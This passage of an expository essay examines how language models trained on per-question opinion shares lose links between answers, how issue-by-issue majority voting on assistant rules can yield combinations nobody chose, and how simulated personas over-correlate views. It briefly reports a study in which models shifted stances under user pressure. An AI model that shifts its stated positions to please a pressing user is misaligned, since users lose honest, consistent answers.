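Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used this loss to train a small language model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct. The data came from OpinionQA, a collection of 1,506 Pew Research Center questions, and the target for each question was the percentage of respondents who chose each answer. Jo evaluated the model by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability is on the wrong answers and how far those are from the right ones. On questions that were not in the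 training data, the average distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 after.

The model therefore learned something about splits that carried over to new questions. But neither the loss nor the Wasserstein distance depends on which answers the same people tend to give. Jo could have used this information for at least some questions, since Wu and Xiao took their linked answers from the same collection.

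Training on individual people's answers doesn't solve the problem if each example contains only one answer. When every respondent's example has the same prompt, averaging the loss over respondents gives the formula above. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes training on single answers from three large surveys. The fit to the splits improved in all 12 combinations of model and survey, but such an improvement is compatible with any pattern of links between answers. Statisticians call the same approach in their own models the independence likelihood, and *Composite Empirical Likelihood* (2015) notes that it permits conclusions only about the separate distributions.

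Adding a person's background to the prompt can restore some of the correlation between answers. In the town with ten policies, naming the resident's group would be enough, because answers within each group are unrelated. Age, sex and education are unlikely to explain the correlation between real opinions so completely.

A model trained to match each question's split separately can still give related answers. When it answers several questions in one conversation, it can take its earlier answers into account, and it may have learned from ordinary text which opinions tend to go together. But the training does nothing to make those links accurate. If researchers instead ask each question in a new conversation and then combine the answers into simulated respondents, they pair the answers at random among respondents with the same description.

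### Independence as a default assumption

There is a respectable argument for treating answers as independent when only the splits are available. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y).$$

Margolin, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Multivariate dependence and genetic networks inference*, explain that among joint distributions with the same splits, the one with independent answers has the highest entropy. An analyst who chose any other distribution would be claiming a link between opinions that the splits give no evidence for.

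But this argument works only if the analyst knows only the splits. Decades of research show that many political opinions are linked, so independence is usually a poor prediction even though it's a reasonable starting point.

Researchers sometimes assume independence because they have no comparable linked data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate opinion in many countries by describing demographic groups to a language model. They estimate the size of each group by multiplying the national shares for attributes such as age, education and religion. Multiplication alone would give every age group the same proportion of graduates, but the method also removes combinations that a language model labels implausible. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the product doesn't give the exact size of each group. In their tests, giving all groups equal weight worked slightly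 better than weighting them by estimated size.

The amount of information that independence leaves out is the *total correlation*, also called multi-information:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} H(P_k) - H(P) = \sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{\prod_k P_k(y_k)}.$$

The difference is zero if the answers are independent and positive otherwise. In the two-question town, it is 2 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits, which is how much worse the independent model did on whole profiles.

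When two equal groups disagree on every question and no member deviates from their group, one answer reveals all the others, so a person's whole set of answers contains only one bit. Counted separately, the *K* answers contain one bit each, or *K* bits in total. The total correlation is the difference, *K* − 1 bits, which is nine bits for ten questions. *Network information and connected correlations*, by Schneidman, Still and colleagues, gives the same result for three perfectly aligned variables, which have a total correlation of two bits.

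In the town with ten policies, where residents follow their group 90% of the time, the total correlation is about 4.3 bits. A resident's profile is therefore 2^4.3, or about 20, times as common in the town as it would be among independent draws, taking the geometric mean across residents. With correlations of 0.15, the total correlation is about 0.46 bits and the factor is about 1.4.

Total correlation also includes links that don't show up in any pair of questions. In the poll described earlier, where everyone says "yes" to either two of the three questions or none, all pairwise correlations are zero but the total correlation is one bit. Schneidman and colleagues show the same result for a rule with the same structure.

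The measure is hard to use on long questionnaires, because the number of possible profiles soon exceeds the number of respondents. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measures the distance from each human respondent to the simulated respondent with the most similar answers, which avoids estimating the share of every profile. It then compares the larger of these distances with the corresponding distances between humans. A score of 1 means the simulated population covers the range of human profiles as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

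They tested 100 questions from each of two US surveys, within groups of people who shared up to eight attributes.

| Simulated population | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct splits and pairwise links | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Correct splits, independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models after correction of their splits | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

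Adding the pairwise links closed roughly three quarters of the gap between independent answers and a human sample in one survey, and nearly two thirds in the other. This suggests that researchers can recover much of what matters without estimating every number in the joint distribution. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the simulated populations with human splits and links perform, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and scored them on the same people.

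Once their splits were right, the language models did slightly better than independent answers, so they had some useful information about links, but they were still well short of a human sample. A standard per-question measure would not have shown the difference, because it gave nearly the same scores to populations with very different coverage. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a similar result from its own tests of simulated respondents, in which drawing each answer independently was the strongest baseline for matching splits and the weakest for matching correlations.

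### When the error shows

This error can't affect someone who asks a chatbot one question and gets one answer, or a calculation that only adds up separate shares. In the town with ten policies, residents support five on average, and so do simulated residents whose answers are drawn independently. But the standard deviation is 4.1 policies among residents and 1.6 among simulated residents, so anyone using the simulation to study polarization would greatly underestimate it.

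The error matters in a conversation that covers several subjects. A user might ask a model to speak as a typical member of the public about streets, then parking, then bus fares. Each reply may sound reasonable, but the user may come to think a combination of opinions is typical when few people hold it.

Losing the correlations between answers matters even more in a simulated public, because researchers use such populations to count people with particular combinations of views. Suppose a campaign in the ten-policy town wants to find residents whose views are divided evenly between the two sides. In a simulation with independent answers, they would make up a quarter of the population, but in the town they are about one resident in 700. Huang and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes by reweighting complete simulated questionnaires to match each question's split, which keeps each respondent's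 answers together.

Combined documents are a less clear case. If a city asks a model for a ten-point transport plan and the model settles each point by a separate draw, there is about a one-in-four chance that each side will win five points. Hardly any residents hold such an evenly mixed set of views, but the plan might be a fair compromise. A plan for everyone doesn't have to match any one person's opinions. The city would be mistaken only if it presented the plan as the views of an actual section of the public.

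### A new stance for each answer or one profile per conversation

A model meant to answer in the population's proportions can draw a new stance for each answer, using only the split on that question. Or it can draw a complete profile from the joint distribution when the conversation begins and answer every question according to that profile. Over many conversations, both methods give the right split on every question, so both satisfy Sorensen and colleagues' distributional condition.

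| | New stance for each answer | One profile per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Splits | Linked answers, or a model of them |
| Split on each question, over many users | Correct | Correct |
| Conversations with ten one-sided answers in the example town | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| Conversations split five-five | 24.6% | 0.15% |
| Chance of a different answer if the user repeats a 50-50 question | 50% | 0, if the model keeps to its profile |

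The difference is easiest to notice when the same question is asked twice. A model that draws a new answer each time will contradict itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who say "yes". This probability is 50% when opinion is evenly divided and 32% when it is divided 80-20.

Drawing one profile is clearly better for simulating survey respondents, but the choice is harder for a chatbot that gives advice. If the chatbot drew one profile for each user in the example town, more than a third of users would hear only one side on all ten subjects, and they might not realize that another user had heard the opposite. Drawing each answer separately would expose most users to both sides, but in an arbitrary mixture that the model probably could not defend with consistent reasons. An overview of both sides might serve these users better than either method.

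Using one profile per conversation also assumes that people's answers are stable. As Wu and Xiao point out, a 60% share could mean that 60% of people reliably say "yes", or that each person has a 60% chance of saying so on any given day. A survey that asks each person once can't distinguish these possibilities. If many people waver, a simulated respondent who never changes their mind would be too consistent.

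Models may also fail to keep to a profile. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 300 conversations in which simulated users pressed ten models on contested subjects. The verdict stayed the same from the first turn through the fifth in only 31.5% of the conversations. Some changes began with a neutral reply or a refusal, so not all were reversals of opinion, but they show how easily a model's stance can move under pressure. *PICon* (2026) repeated basic questions to AI characters in new sessions and found that the same persona description did not guarantee the same answers. Changing the order of the questions could alter the replies even without random sampling.

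Developers who have no complete profiles to draw from can build one as the conversation proceeds, by drawing each answer in light of the earlier ones. In principle, the order makes no difference, because

$$P(y_1)\,P(y_2\mid y_1) = P(y_2)\,P(y_1\mid y_2).$$

Wu and Xiao tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option. They started from people's answers to one question, had the model fill in two more, and then reversed the order of those two. The reversal moved 8.8% of the simulated population to different profiles in a set of questions about finances and 11.9% in a set about race. A chatbot with the same inconsistency would represent a different public depending on whether users asked about parking or streets first.

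## Taking the majority answer to each question

A model that answers in the population's proportions can tell different users different things. But a company writing rules for a model needs one fixed set, and the simplest way to get it from public votes is to adopt the most popular answer to each question. The company can compute this *issue-by-issue majority* from each question's split alone. Whether people like the resulting rules also depends on how their answers to different questions are correlated, and the majority answers may form a combination that nobody chose.

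### A winning combination without a single vote

Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker give an example in which 13 voters elect a president, a senator and a representative. A Democrat (D) and a Republican (R) compete for each office, so there are eight ways to fill in the ballot. RDD, for example, is a vote for a Republican president and a Democratic senator and representative.

| Combination | DDD | RDR | RRD | DDR | DRD | DRR | RRR | RDD |
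|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Votes** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Republican wins the presidency by 7 votes to 6, and the Democrats win the other two offices by the same margin. The result, RDD, is the only combination that no voter chose.

With two questions, at least one person must hold both majority answers, because two majorities of the same group always overlap. But few people may hold both. In 1993 the US House of Representatives approved both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, but only 18% of members voted for both. The budget passed without any Republican votes, while 75% of Republicans and only 40% of Democrats backed the trade agreement.

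For more questions, write *mⱼ* for the share of people on the winning side of question *j*. Each question rules out the 1 − *mⱼ* who voted the other way, so the share *s* who hold the complete winning combination satisfies

$$s \;\ge\; 1-\sum_{j=1}^{K}(1-m_j).$$

If three questions are each decided 60-40, there may be nobody who holds all three majority answers, because the three 40% minorities can together include everyone. With ten questions, the majorities must average more than 90% to guarantee that someone holds all ten majority answers.

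Brams and colleagues found a real case in California, where voters faced 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. They examined images of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County. The county's majorities favoured 11 propositions and opposed 17, but none of the voters in the data had sided with the majority on all 28.

The finding is less surprising than it sounds because 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, so more than 99% of them had to have no voters. If every proposition had been decided 60-40 and people's answers had been unrelated, only about one voter in the county would have matched all 28 majorities. Abstentions made a match even less likely, since at least 7% of voters skipped each proposition.

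Three of the propositions, all on borrowing for environmental projects, are more informative. Majorities in the county approved two and rejected the third. Fewer than 6% of voters chose that combination, which was the fifth most common of the eight possible. Another 26% voted for all three measures, and 25% voted against all three.

### Why the result may still be a good compromise

A combination that is nobody's first choice can be close to what many people want. In the 13-voter example, nine voters agree with RDD on two of the three offices. The most popular combinations do worse by this standard:

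| Combination | Voters who chose it | Total agreements, out of 39 | Voters who agree on at least two offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDD | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| DDD | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| RDR | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| RRD | 3 | 20 | 5 |

The total in the third column counts every office on which a voter agrees with the combination. For any combination *z*, it is

$$A(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{K} n_j(z_j),$$

where *nⱼ*(*zⱼ*) is the number of voters who gave answer *zⱼ* to question *j*. Each term involves only one question, so choosing the most popular answer to each question gives the highest possible total. No other way of setting the rules can produce more agreement with voters, counted question by question.

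Brams and colleagues express this result in points in their Theorem 1. Each ballot gives a combination one point for every office where the two agree and takes away one point for every office where they differ. RDD gets 3 points, compared with 1 point each for DDD, RDR and RRD. The one voter who chose its exact opposite, DRR, takes away 3 points, but the other 12 voters, who each partly agree with RDD, together add 6. Brams and colleagues point out that electing people office by office is therefore equivalent to a form of Borda count, a voting system that awards points according to how highly each voter ranks an option.

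Adopting the most popular complete ballot instead would be hard to defend when there are many questions. In Los Angeles County, the most common ballot was blank on all 28 propositions (1.75% of voters), and the next most common was "no" on all of them (1.72%). Adopting the most common ballot that wasn't blank would have let fewer than 2% of voters defeat 11 measures that had majority support.

Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) give a further argument for the issue-by-issue majority in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. They assume that people compare two combinations of answers by counting the questions on which they agree with each, and that everyone gives the questions the same relative importance. Any combination that departs from the majority on some question would then lose a vote against the same combination with that one answer changed.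 So if any combination can survive a vote against every other, it is the issue-by-issue majority.

### When most voters lose on most questions

A high total can hide an uneven distribution of agreement. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe noted in 1976 that following the majority on each question can leave most voters on the losing side of most questions. Baharav and colleagues illustrate *Anscombe's paradox* with five voters:

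| Voter | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Questions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | |

"Yes" wins each question by three votes to two. Voters 4 and 5 get everything they wanted, while the other three lose on two questions out of three. If all five then voted on the whole result, those three would form a majority to reject it, and they would also form a majority for the opposite answers. The "yes" answers still match more of the voters' individual answers than the opposite answers do, by nine to six, but six of those nine matches come from voters 4 and 5.

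Population B from the previous section consists of two copies of each of these voters. It has the same splits and pairwise correlations as population A, but eight of population A's ten members agree with the majority on at least two questions, compared with four in population B. A company that knew only the splits and pairwise correlations therefore could not tell whether most people would be content with the majority's rules.

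The correlation between any two answers in the five-voter table is only 0.17, close to the average between political issues in US surveys, so Anscombe's paradox doesn't require unusually strong correlations. But a large simulated population cannot produce the paradox if each question's split is matched separately and the answers are independent. Each simulated person is then more likely than not to be on the winning side of any question, whether or not they are on the winning side of the others. With the same 60-40 splits as the table, about 65% of the simulated population would agree with the majority on at least two of the three questions.

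*Ostrogorski's paradox* concerns a choice between two ready-made platforms. It takes its name from Moisei Ostrogorski, who criticized party-based government in 1902. In an example from Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, each voter supports whichever of two parties they agree with on more issues:

| Voter | Economic policy | Social policy | Foreign policy | Party supported |
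|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mountain | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| 2 | Plain | Plain | Mountain | Plain |
| 3 | Mountain | Plain | Mountain | Mountain |
| **Majority** | **Mountain** | **Plain** | **Mountain** | **Plain** |

The Plain Party wins the election, although most voters prefer the Mountain Party's position on two of the three issues. In a stricter version of the paradox, the winning party has the less popular position on every issue. The five voters in the earlier table would produce this outcome if one party stood for "yes" on everything and the other for "no". A company could therefore get one result by asking people to choose between two complete rulebooks and a different result by asking the same people about each rule.

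Baharav and colleagues use the name "Ostrogorski's paradox" for a related situation, in which the combination of majority answers would lose a vote against some other combination. Grandi's three-voter example does not fit this definition, because no other combination would beat the majority answers.

### Conditions that rule these paradoxes out

Carl Wagner proved in 1983 that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning sides average at least three quarters of the vote. To see why, suppose that more than half of the voters lose on most questions. Those voters agree with less than half of the results, and the remaining voters can't agree with more than all of them. Average agreement must then be below

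$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times 1=\tfrac34.$$

But average agreement is the same thing as the average size of the winning side, so it can't also be three quarters or more.

Baharav and colleagues extended this rule to voters who disagree about which questions matter most, weighting each vote by how important the question is to the voter. They also proved that if everyone weighs the questions alike and every winning side has at least three quarters of the vote, no other combination of answers can beat the issue-by-issue majority. These results suggest that widely popular rules are fairly safe, but they give no such assurance for questions that divide the public 60-40. The principles selected for Collective Constitutional AI would pass the averaging test if its two opinion groups were equally large, because the cutoff would then imply average agreement of at least 85%.

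Baharav and colleagues proved that the issue-by-issue majority never loses to another combination, even when the questions are closely divided, if everyone weighs the questions alike and people's answers have a structure that Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé called *single-switch*. Answers have this structure if the questions can be ordered, reversing the wording of some if necessary, so that each person's "yes" answers form an unbroken run starting at either end. With five questions, someone could say "yes" to only the first two or only the last three, but not to only the third. Baharav and colleagues also found a fast way to test for the structure.

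Few large surveys are likely to pass this test. Whenever the structure is absent, a conflict among three or four voters is enough to show it, as with voters 1 to 4 in the five-voter table. Without the structure, it can be very hard to tell whether another combination would win. Baharav and colleagues proved that the problem is "co-NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They see this as a consolation, because opponents of the result would also struggle to find a combination that beats it.

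A company that discovers Anscombe's paradox can often fix it with little loss of total agreement. If it changed the answer to question 3 in the five-voter table from "yes" to "no", total agreement would fall only from nine to eight, but the number of voters who agree with most of the result would rise from two to four. Baharav and colleagues proved that when people agree on how important each question is, there is always a combination of answers that has at least as many supporters as opponents and matches the majority on more than half of the questions, weighted by importance.

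That guarantee no longer holds when people weigh questions differently. Suppose everyone agrees on one question, but on another ten people want "yes" and eleven want "no". If each of the ten gives the disputed question 66% of their total weight and each of the eleven gives it about 55%, "yes" gets more total weight, 6.6 to 6.0. Yet the eleven would reject any combination that includes "yes". A company that asks only for "yes" or "no" answers cannot detect this conflict.

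### When the majority's answers contradict each other

So far, every combination of answers has been logically possible, but people may dislike the winning one. A different problem arises when some answers follow from others. In the standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

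| Judge | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each judge follows the law, but the three majority answers together violate it. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and the general problem is known as the *discursive dilemma*. In *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, Pigozzi (2005) compares it with Ostrogorski's paradox, where the result depends on whether one counts votes by issue or by party. Neither of those results contradicts itself, whereas the judges' majority answers are logically inconsistent.

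List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. They consider two or more people who judge at least two basic propositions, *P* and *Q*, together with "*P* and *Q*" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (for every proposition, the person accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person accepts whatever follows from their other judgments). List and Pettit then set three conditions for any procedure that turns individual judgments into collective ones:

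- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible set of such individual judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on people's judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

Their theorem states that no procedure can satisfy all three conditions and always produce collective judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

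The judges' case contains most of the proof. Let *P* be "there was a valid contract" and *Q* be "there was a breach". Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters determines whether the group accepts a proposition. *P*, *Q* and "not both" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", which implies *P*, but it has rejected *P*.

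Larger odd-numbered groups face the same problem if the extra people come in pairs, one accepting both propositions and one accepting neither. In an even-numbered group, "*P* and *Q*" can tie with its negation, and the group must then accept both statements or neither. Requiring two thirds instead of a simple majority would not help, because the proof doesn't rely on a threshold.

Grandi shows that with an odd number of voters, majority answers are always consistent if the restrictions on people's answers can be broken down into rules that each involve at most two questions. For example, suppose everyone who wants a chatbot to give legal advice also wants it to discuss the law. There can't be a majority for legal advice and another against discussing the law, because at least one person would be in both majorities and would break that rule. The judges' rule connects three answers and can't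 be broken down this way.

### Ways around the theorem

A group can avoid contradiction by giving up one of List and Pettit's requirements. The judges could vote only on the contract and the breach, and derive liability from the results. This *premise-based procedure* gives up systematicity, because it treats the conclusion differently from the premises. The court would then hold the defendant liable, even though two of the three judges disagree.

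Voting on the premises can produce a decision that everyone opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so voting on the premises would impose the sacrifice on them. Groups may also disagree about which propositions are the premises.

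The opposite approach is to vote only on the conclusion, which respects the majority's decision but provides no agreed reasons for it. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager argue that this is often right when people are expressing preferences. In their example, three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care about the food but disagree about which place is better. Jane thinks the ribs are better but prefers the bistro because it is nearby. Voting on reasons would make food the criterion and lead to the rib restaurant, although two of the three friends want to go to the bistro. Reasons matter more when the question has an answer that does not depend on what anyone wants, such as whether there was a contract.

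A group can also leave some questions undecided. If there are *k* questions and the group accepts only answers with more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the vote, fewer than 1/*k* of its members disagree with each accepted answer. At least one member therefore agrees with every accepted answer, and since that member's views are consistent, so are the accepted answers. But with ten questions the threshold is 90%, so the group might decide very little.

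List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting is consistent if people can be arranged from left to right so that, on every question, those who say "yes" are all on one side of those who say "no". If the number of people is odd, the person in the middle is on the winning side of every question, so the majority answers are that person's own answers and can't form a combination that nobody chose. Real opinions are much too weakly correlated for such an arrangement, which would require any two evenly divided questions to have a correlation of 1 or −1.

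Finally, a group can give up anonymity and let one person decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List later proved that for sufficiently connected questions, dictatorships are the only procedures that settle each proposition separately, respect unanimous judgments, and always give complete, consistent results.

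### A short list of rules for an assistant

A company could run into several of these problems in a single consultation. Suppose it asks 90 people eight yes-or-no questions about how its assistant should behave. Two are about style, namely whether the assistant should be informal and whether it should keep its answers short. If people's view on one doesn't depend on the result of the other, following the majority on each is a sensible compromise, even if few people wanted that combination.

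Three more questions concern a request for instructions on disabling a car alarm. Everyone accepts that the assistant should refuse if the instructions could cause serious harm and are hard to find elsewhere, and should otherwise answer. Thirty people think that both conditions hold, 30 think that only the first does, and 30 think that only the second does. In three separate votes, each 60 to 30, the participants find that the instructions could cause serious harm, that they are hard to find, and that the assistant should answer. The company can't publish all three findings without contradicting the agreed rule. The best remedy is probably a search rather than a voting procedure, since the company could use one to settle the factual question of whether the instructions are hard to find. If they turn out to be easy to find, the assistant should answer under the agreed rule.

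The last three questions are about safeguards for when users ask about medicines. Participants vote on whether the assistant should give exact doses, whether it should skip asking about the user's age and health, and whether it should leave out a warning to check with a pharmacist. Each participant thinks one safeguard is enough, but they disagree about which to keep.

| Participants | Give exact doses? | Skip the health questions? | Leave out the warning? |
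|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | yes | yes | no |
| 30 | yes | no | yes |
| 30 | no | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |

Taking the majority answer to each question removes all three safeguards. Every participant agrees with two of the three majority answers, so Anscombe's paradox does not arise. That makes 180 agreements out of a possible 270, compared with 150 for any combination that people actually chose. But all 90 participants may regard removing all three safeguards as the worst of the eight possible combinations, because each voted to drop two on the understanding that the third would remain.

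The case for the issue-by-issue majority fails here because it adds up agreements as if each answer's value didn't depend on the others. Grandi notes that Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou found the same problem in elections, where the winning combination can lose to every other combination in a direct vote. Requiring a larger majority wouldn't prevent this. If a different quarter of participants wanted to keep each of four safeguards, 75% would vote to drop each one, so even a three-quarters rule would leave the assistant with none.

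The company could instead ask people to vote on whole combinations. Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters rank the combinations or approve as many as they like. With approval voting, every participant could approve all seven combinations that include at least one safeguard. The company could also hold the three votes one after another and announce each result before the next vote. If the first two safeguards had already been voted down, all 90 people would vote to keep the third. The order would matter, because the safeguard voted on last would have the best chance of surviving.

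Three questions give eight combinations, which is about as many as Brams and colleagues think voters can comfortably rank. All eight questions in the consultation would give 256. The company would therefore have to work out beforehand which questions affect one another, and it could not learn that from the splits in an earlier poll.

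## How well language models reproduce the links between opinions

A company that has only the splits from a poll might ask a language model which opinions tend to go together. Research so far suggests that models can identify these links fairly well, at least for American political opinions. But when researchers prompt a model to answer as individual members of the public, its answers usually follow party lines and other stereotypes much more closely than real people's answers do.

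### Early simulations

Argyle and colleagues (2023) made the approach popular. They gave GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, short descriptions of real respondents to the American National Election Studies and had it answer as each of them. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the simulated answers had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human ones. These correlations measure how well simulated answers match human ones, but not how answers to different questions are linked. Argyle and colleagues also proposed a test of these links, called "pattern correspondence", which requires ideas, demographics and behaviour to be related in the simulated data as they are in the human data.

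Bisbee and colleagues (2024) soon found that simulated answers varied too little and misrepresented differences within the population. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but later research has mostly used the same method of describing a person to the model and asking for an answer.

### A test with group averages

Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making a model answer as a member of a group: persona prompting, which tells the model whom to answer as, and fine-tuning, which here meant training the model further on posts by members of the group. For fine-tuning, they used OpinionGPT, a set of add-ons to a small language model, trained on Reddit forums where people ask questions of Germans, women, conservatives and other groups.

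They chose ten groups that both OpinionGPT and the World Values Survey cover: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people in the Middle East. For each group, the model answered 193 survey questions 500 times each. The comparison of links then had four steps:

1. Calculate each group's average answer to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose answers have no natural order.
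2. Correlate every pair of the remaining 175 questions across the ten groups, which gives 15,225 correlations.
3. Do the same with the human answers.
4. Measure how closely the two sets of correlations agree.

| | Agreement with the human pattern (1 is perfect) | Typical error in a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
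| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

OpinionGPT matched the splits better, improving more than persona prompting for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompting better reproduced which questions go together, although the sizes of its correlations were slightly further from the human ones. When Williams and colleagues averaged the questions within 12 broad topics, agreement rose to 0.240 for persona prompting and fell to −0.018 for OpinionGPT. They suggest that OpinionGPT's separately trained add-ons may diverge, whereas every persona's answers come from the same model. Both methods were still so far below the human ceiling of 0.999 that the difference between them is minor.

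These correlations are between group averages, not between individuals' answers. A positive value means that groups with a high average on one question tend to have a high average on the other, but the people within a group need not show the same pattern. Correlations between averages can also be far stronger than those between individuals. The error of the shuffled baseline implies that the human correlations in this test had a typical size of about 0.78, while Baldassarri and Gelman found an average of 0.15 between individual Americans' opinions. Differences between Germany, the Middle East and the Americas probably explain much of the gap.

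The test covered one small model, Phi-3 Mini, which answered each question separately, so no two answers belonged to the same simulated person. It shows that the model poorly reproduced the differences between groups, but it can't show whether a model's simulated individuals hold realistic combinations of views.

### Opinions linked too tightly

Studies that simulate individuals have mostly found that models link opinions too strongly. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) gave 28 models personas with demographic traits and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with responses from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans.

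One measure of constraint was the share of variation that the first principal component accounts for. The other was based on the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when no answers are correlated and falls towards 0 as some answers become predictable from the rest. The models' personas had substantially higher constraint than real people. They also exaggerated the main dimension of disagreement and lacked the secondary ones, so they probably included too few people who are on the left about some subjects and on the right about others.

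Accounting for the personas' demographic traits reduced constraint far more in the models than among humans, so the traits in the prompt were responsible for much of the models' excess constraint.

Bang and colleagues found the same problem with more recent models. They gave the models each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and compared the simulated answers with the real ones from three US surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as among humans, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. The figures below come from the survey on climate, taxes, veterans' care and other policies. Each is the simulated value divided by the human value, so 1 would be an exact match.

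| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers in different policy areas | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Bang and colleagues write that the simulated public answers like a population of ideologues, who made up 2.5% of Converse's sample. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, had the largest errors. But it answered all of a persona's questions in a single reply, while the other two answered them one at a time. Having its earlier answers in context may have made it more consistent, so the comparison doesn't establish that more advanced models simulate the public less accurately, though it does suggest that progress in AI has not removed the problem.

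Bang and colleagues adjusted the two open models' answers to match the human split on every question, but this helped only a little. Opinions in different policy areas were still 1.54 and 2.43 times as correlated in the models as among humans.

Adding randomness by raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its output less predictable, can lower the correlations, but for the wrong reason, because it makes each answer less reliable, as measurement error does in human surveys. Longer life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes had a similar effect. With these methods, Qwen's simulated people moved to the other side of the scale in 15% to 18% of cases when asked the same question twice, whereas real respondents did so in 8% of cases after ten days. Real people's disagreements with their party last, so Bang and colleagues' own remedy gives each persona stable disagreements with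 its party.

### How a label in the prompt creates a link

Demographic labels can produce correlations even when a model answers every question separately. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how strongly labels determine a model's answers. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real people from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and calculated

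$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}$$

for each question. A value of 0 means that the groups have the same average answer. A value of 1 means that everyone in a group answers alike, so that the label settles the answer completely.

The models' values were too high for almost every combination of question and group. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' opinions on gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% among people and up to 67% in the models. On a World Values Survey question about whether the government should provide for everyone, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, but the gap was 74 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers. Sonnet also exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku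 4.5 did.

Chen and colleagues did not measure links between questions, but their figures imply something about them. When a population consists of groups, the correlation between two answers has two parts:

$$r = r_B\,\eta_1\eta_2 + r_W\sqrt{(1-\eta_1^2)(1-\eta_2^2)}.$$

Here *r_B* is the correlation between the groups' average answers, weighted by group size, and *r_W* is the correlation among people in the same group. The first part is the link that the label creates. Its size can't exceed *η*₁*η*₂, which for gender roles and confidence in banks is about 0.04 among real Americans. With the models' values of 60% and 67%, it could be as large as 0.63. A simulation can therefore closely link two nearly unrelated opinions simply because the model treats both as matters of political identity.

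The same formula explains why some simulations link opinions too loosely and others too tightly. Baldassarri and Gelman found an average correlation of 0.17 between an issue and party identification, which means that party explains about 3% of the variation in a typical answer. Even if the parties' average answers on two issues are perfectly correlated, party contributes only 0.03 to the average correlation of 0.15 between the issues, so most of the link exists among people within the same party.

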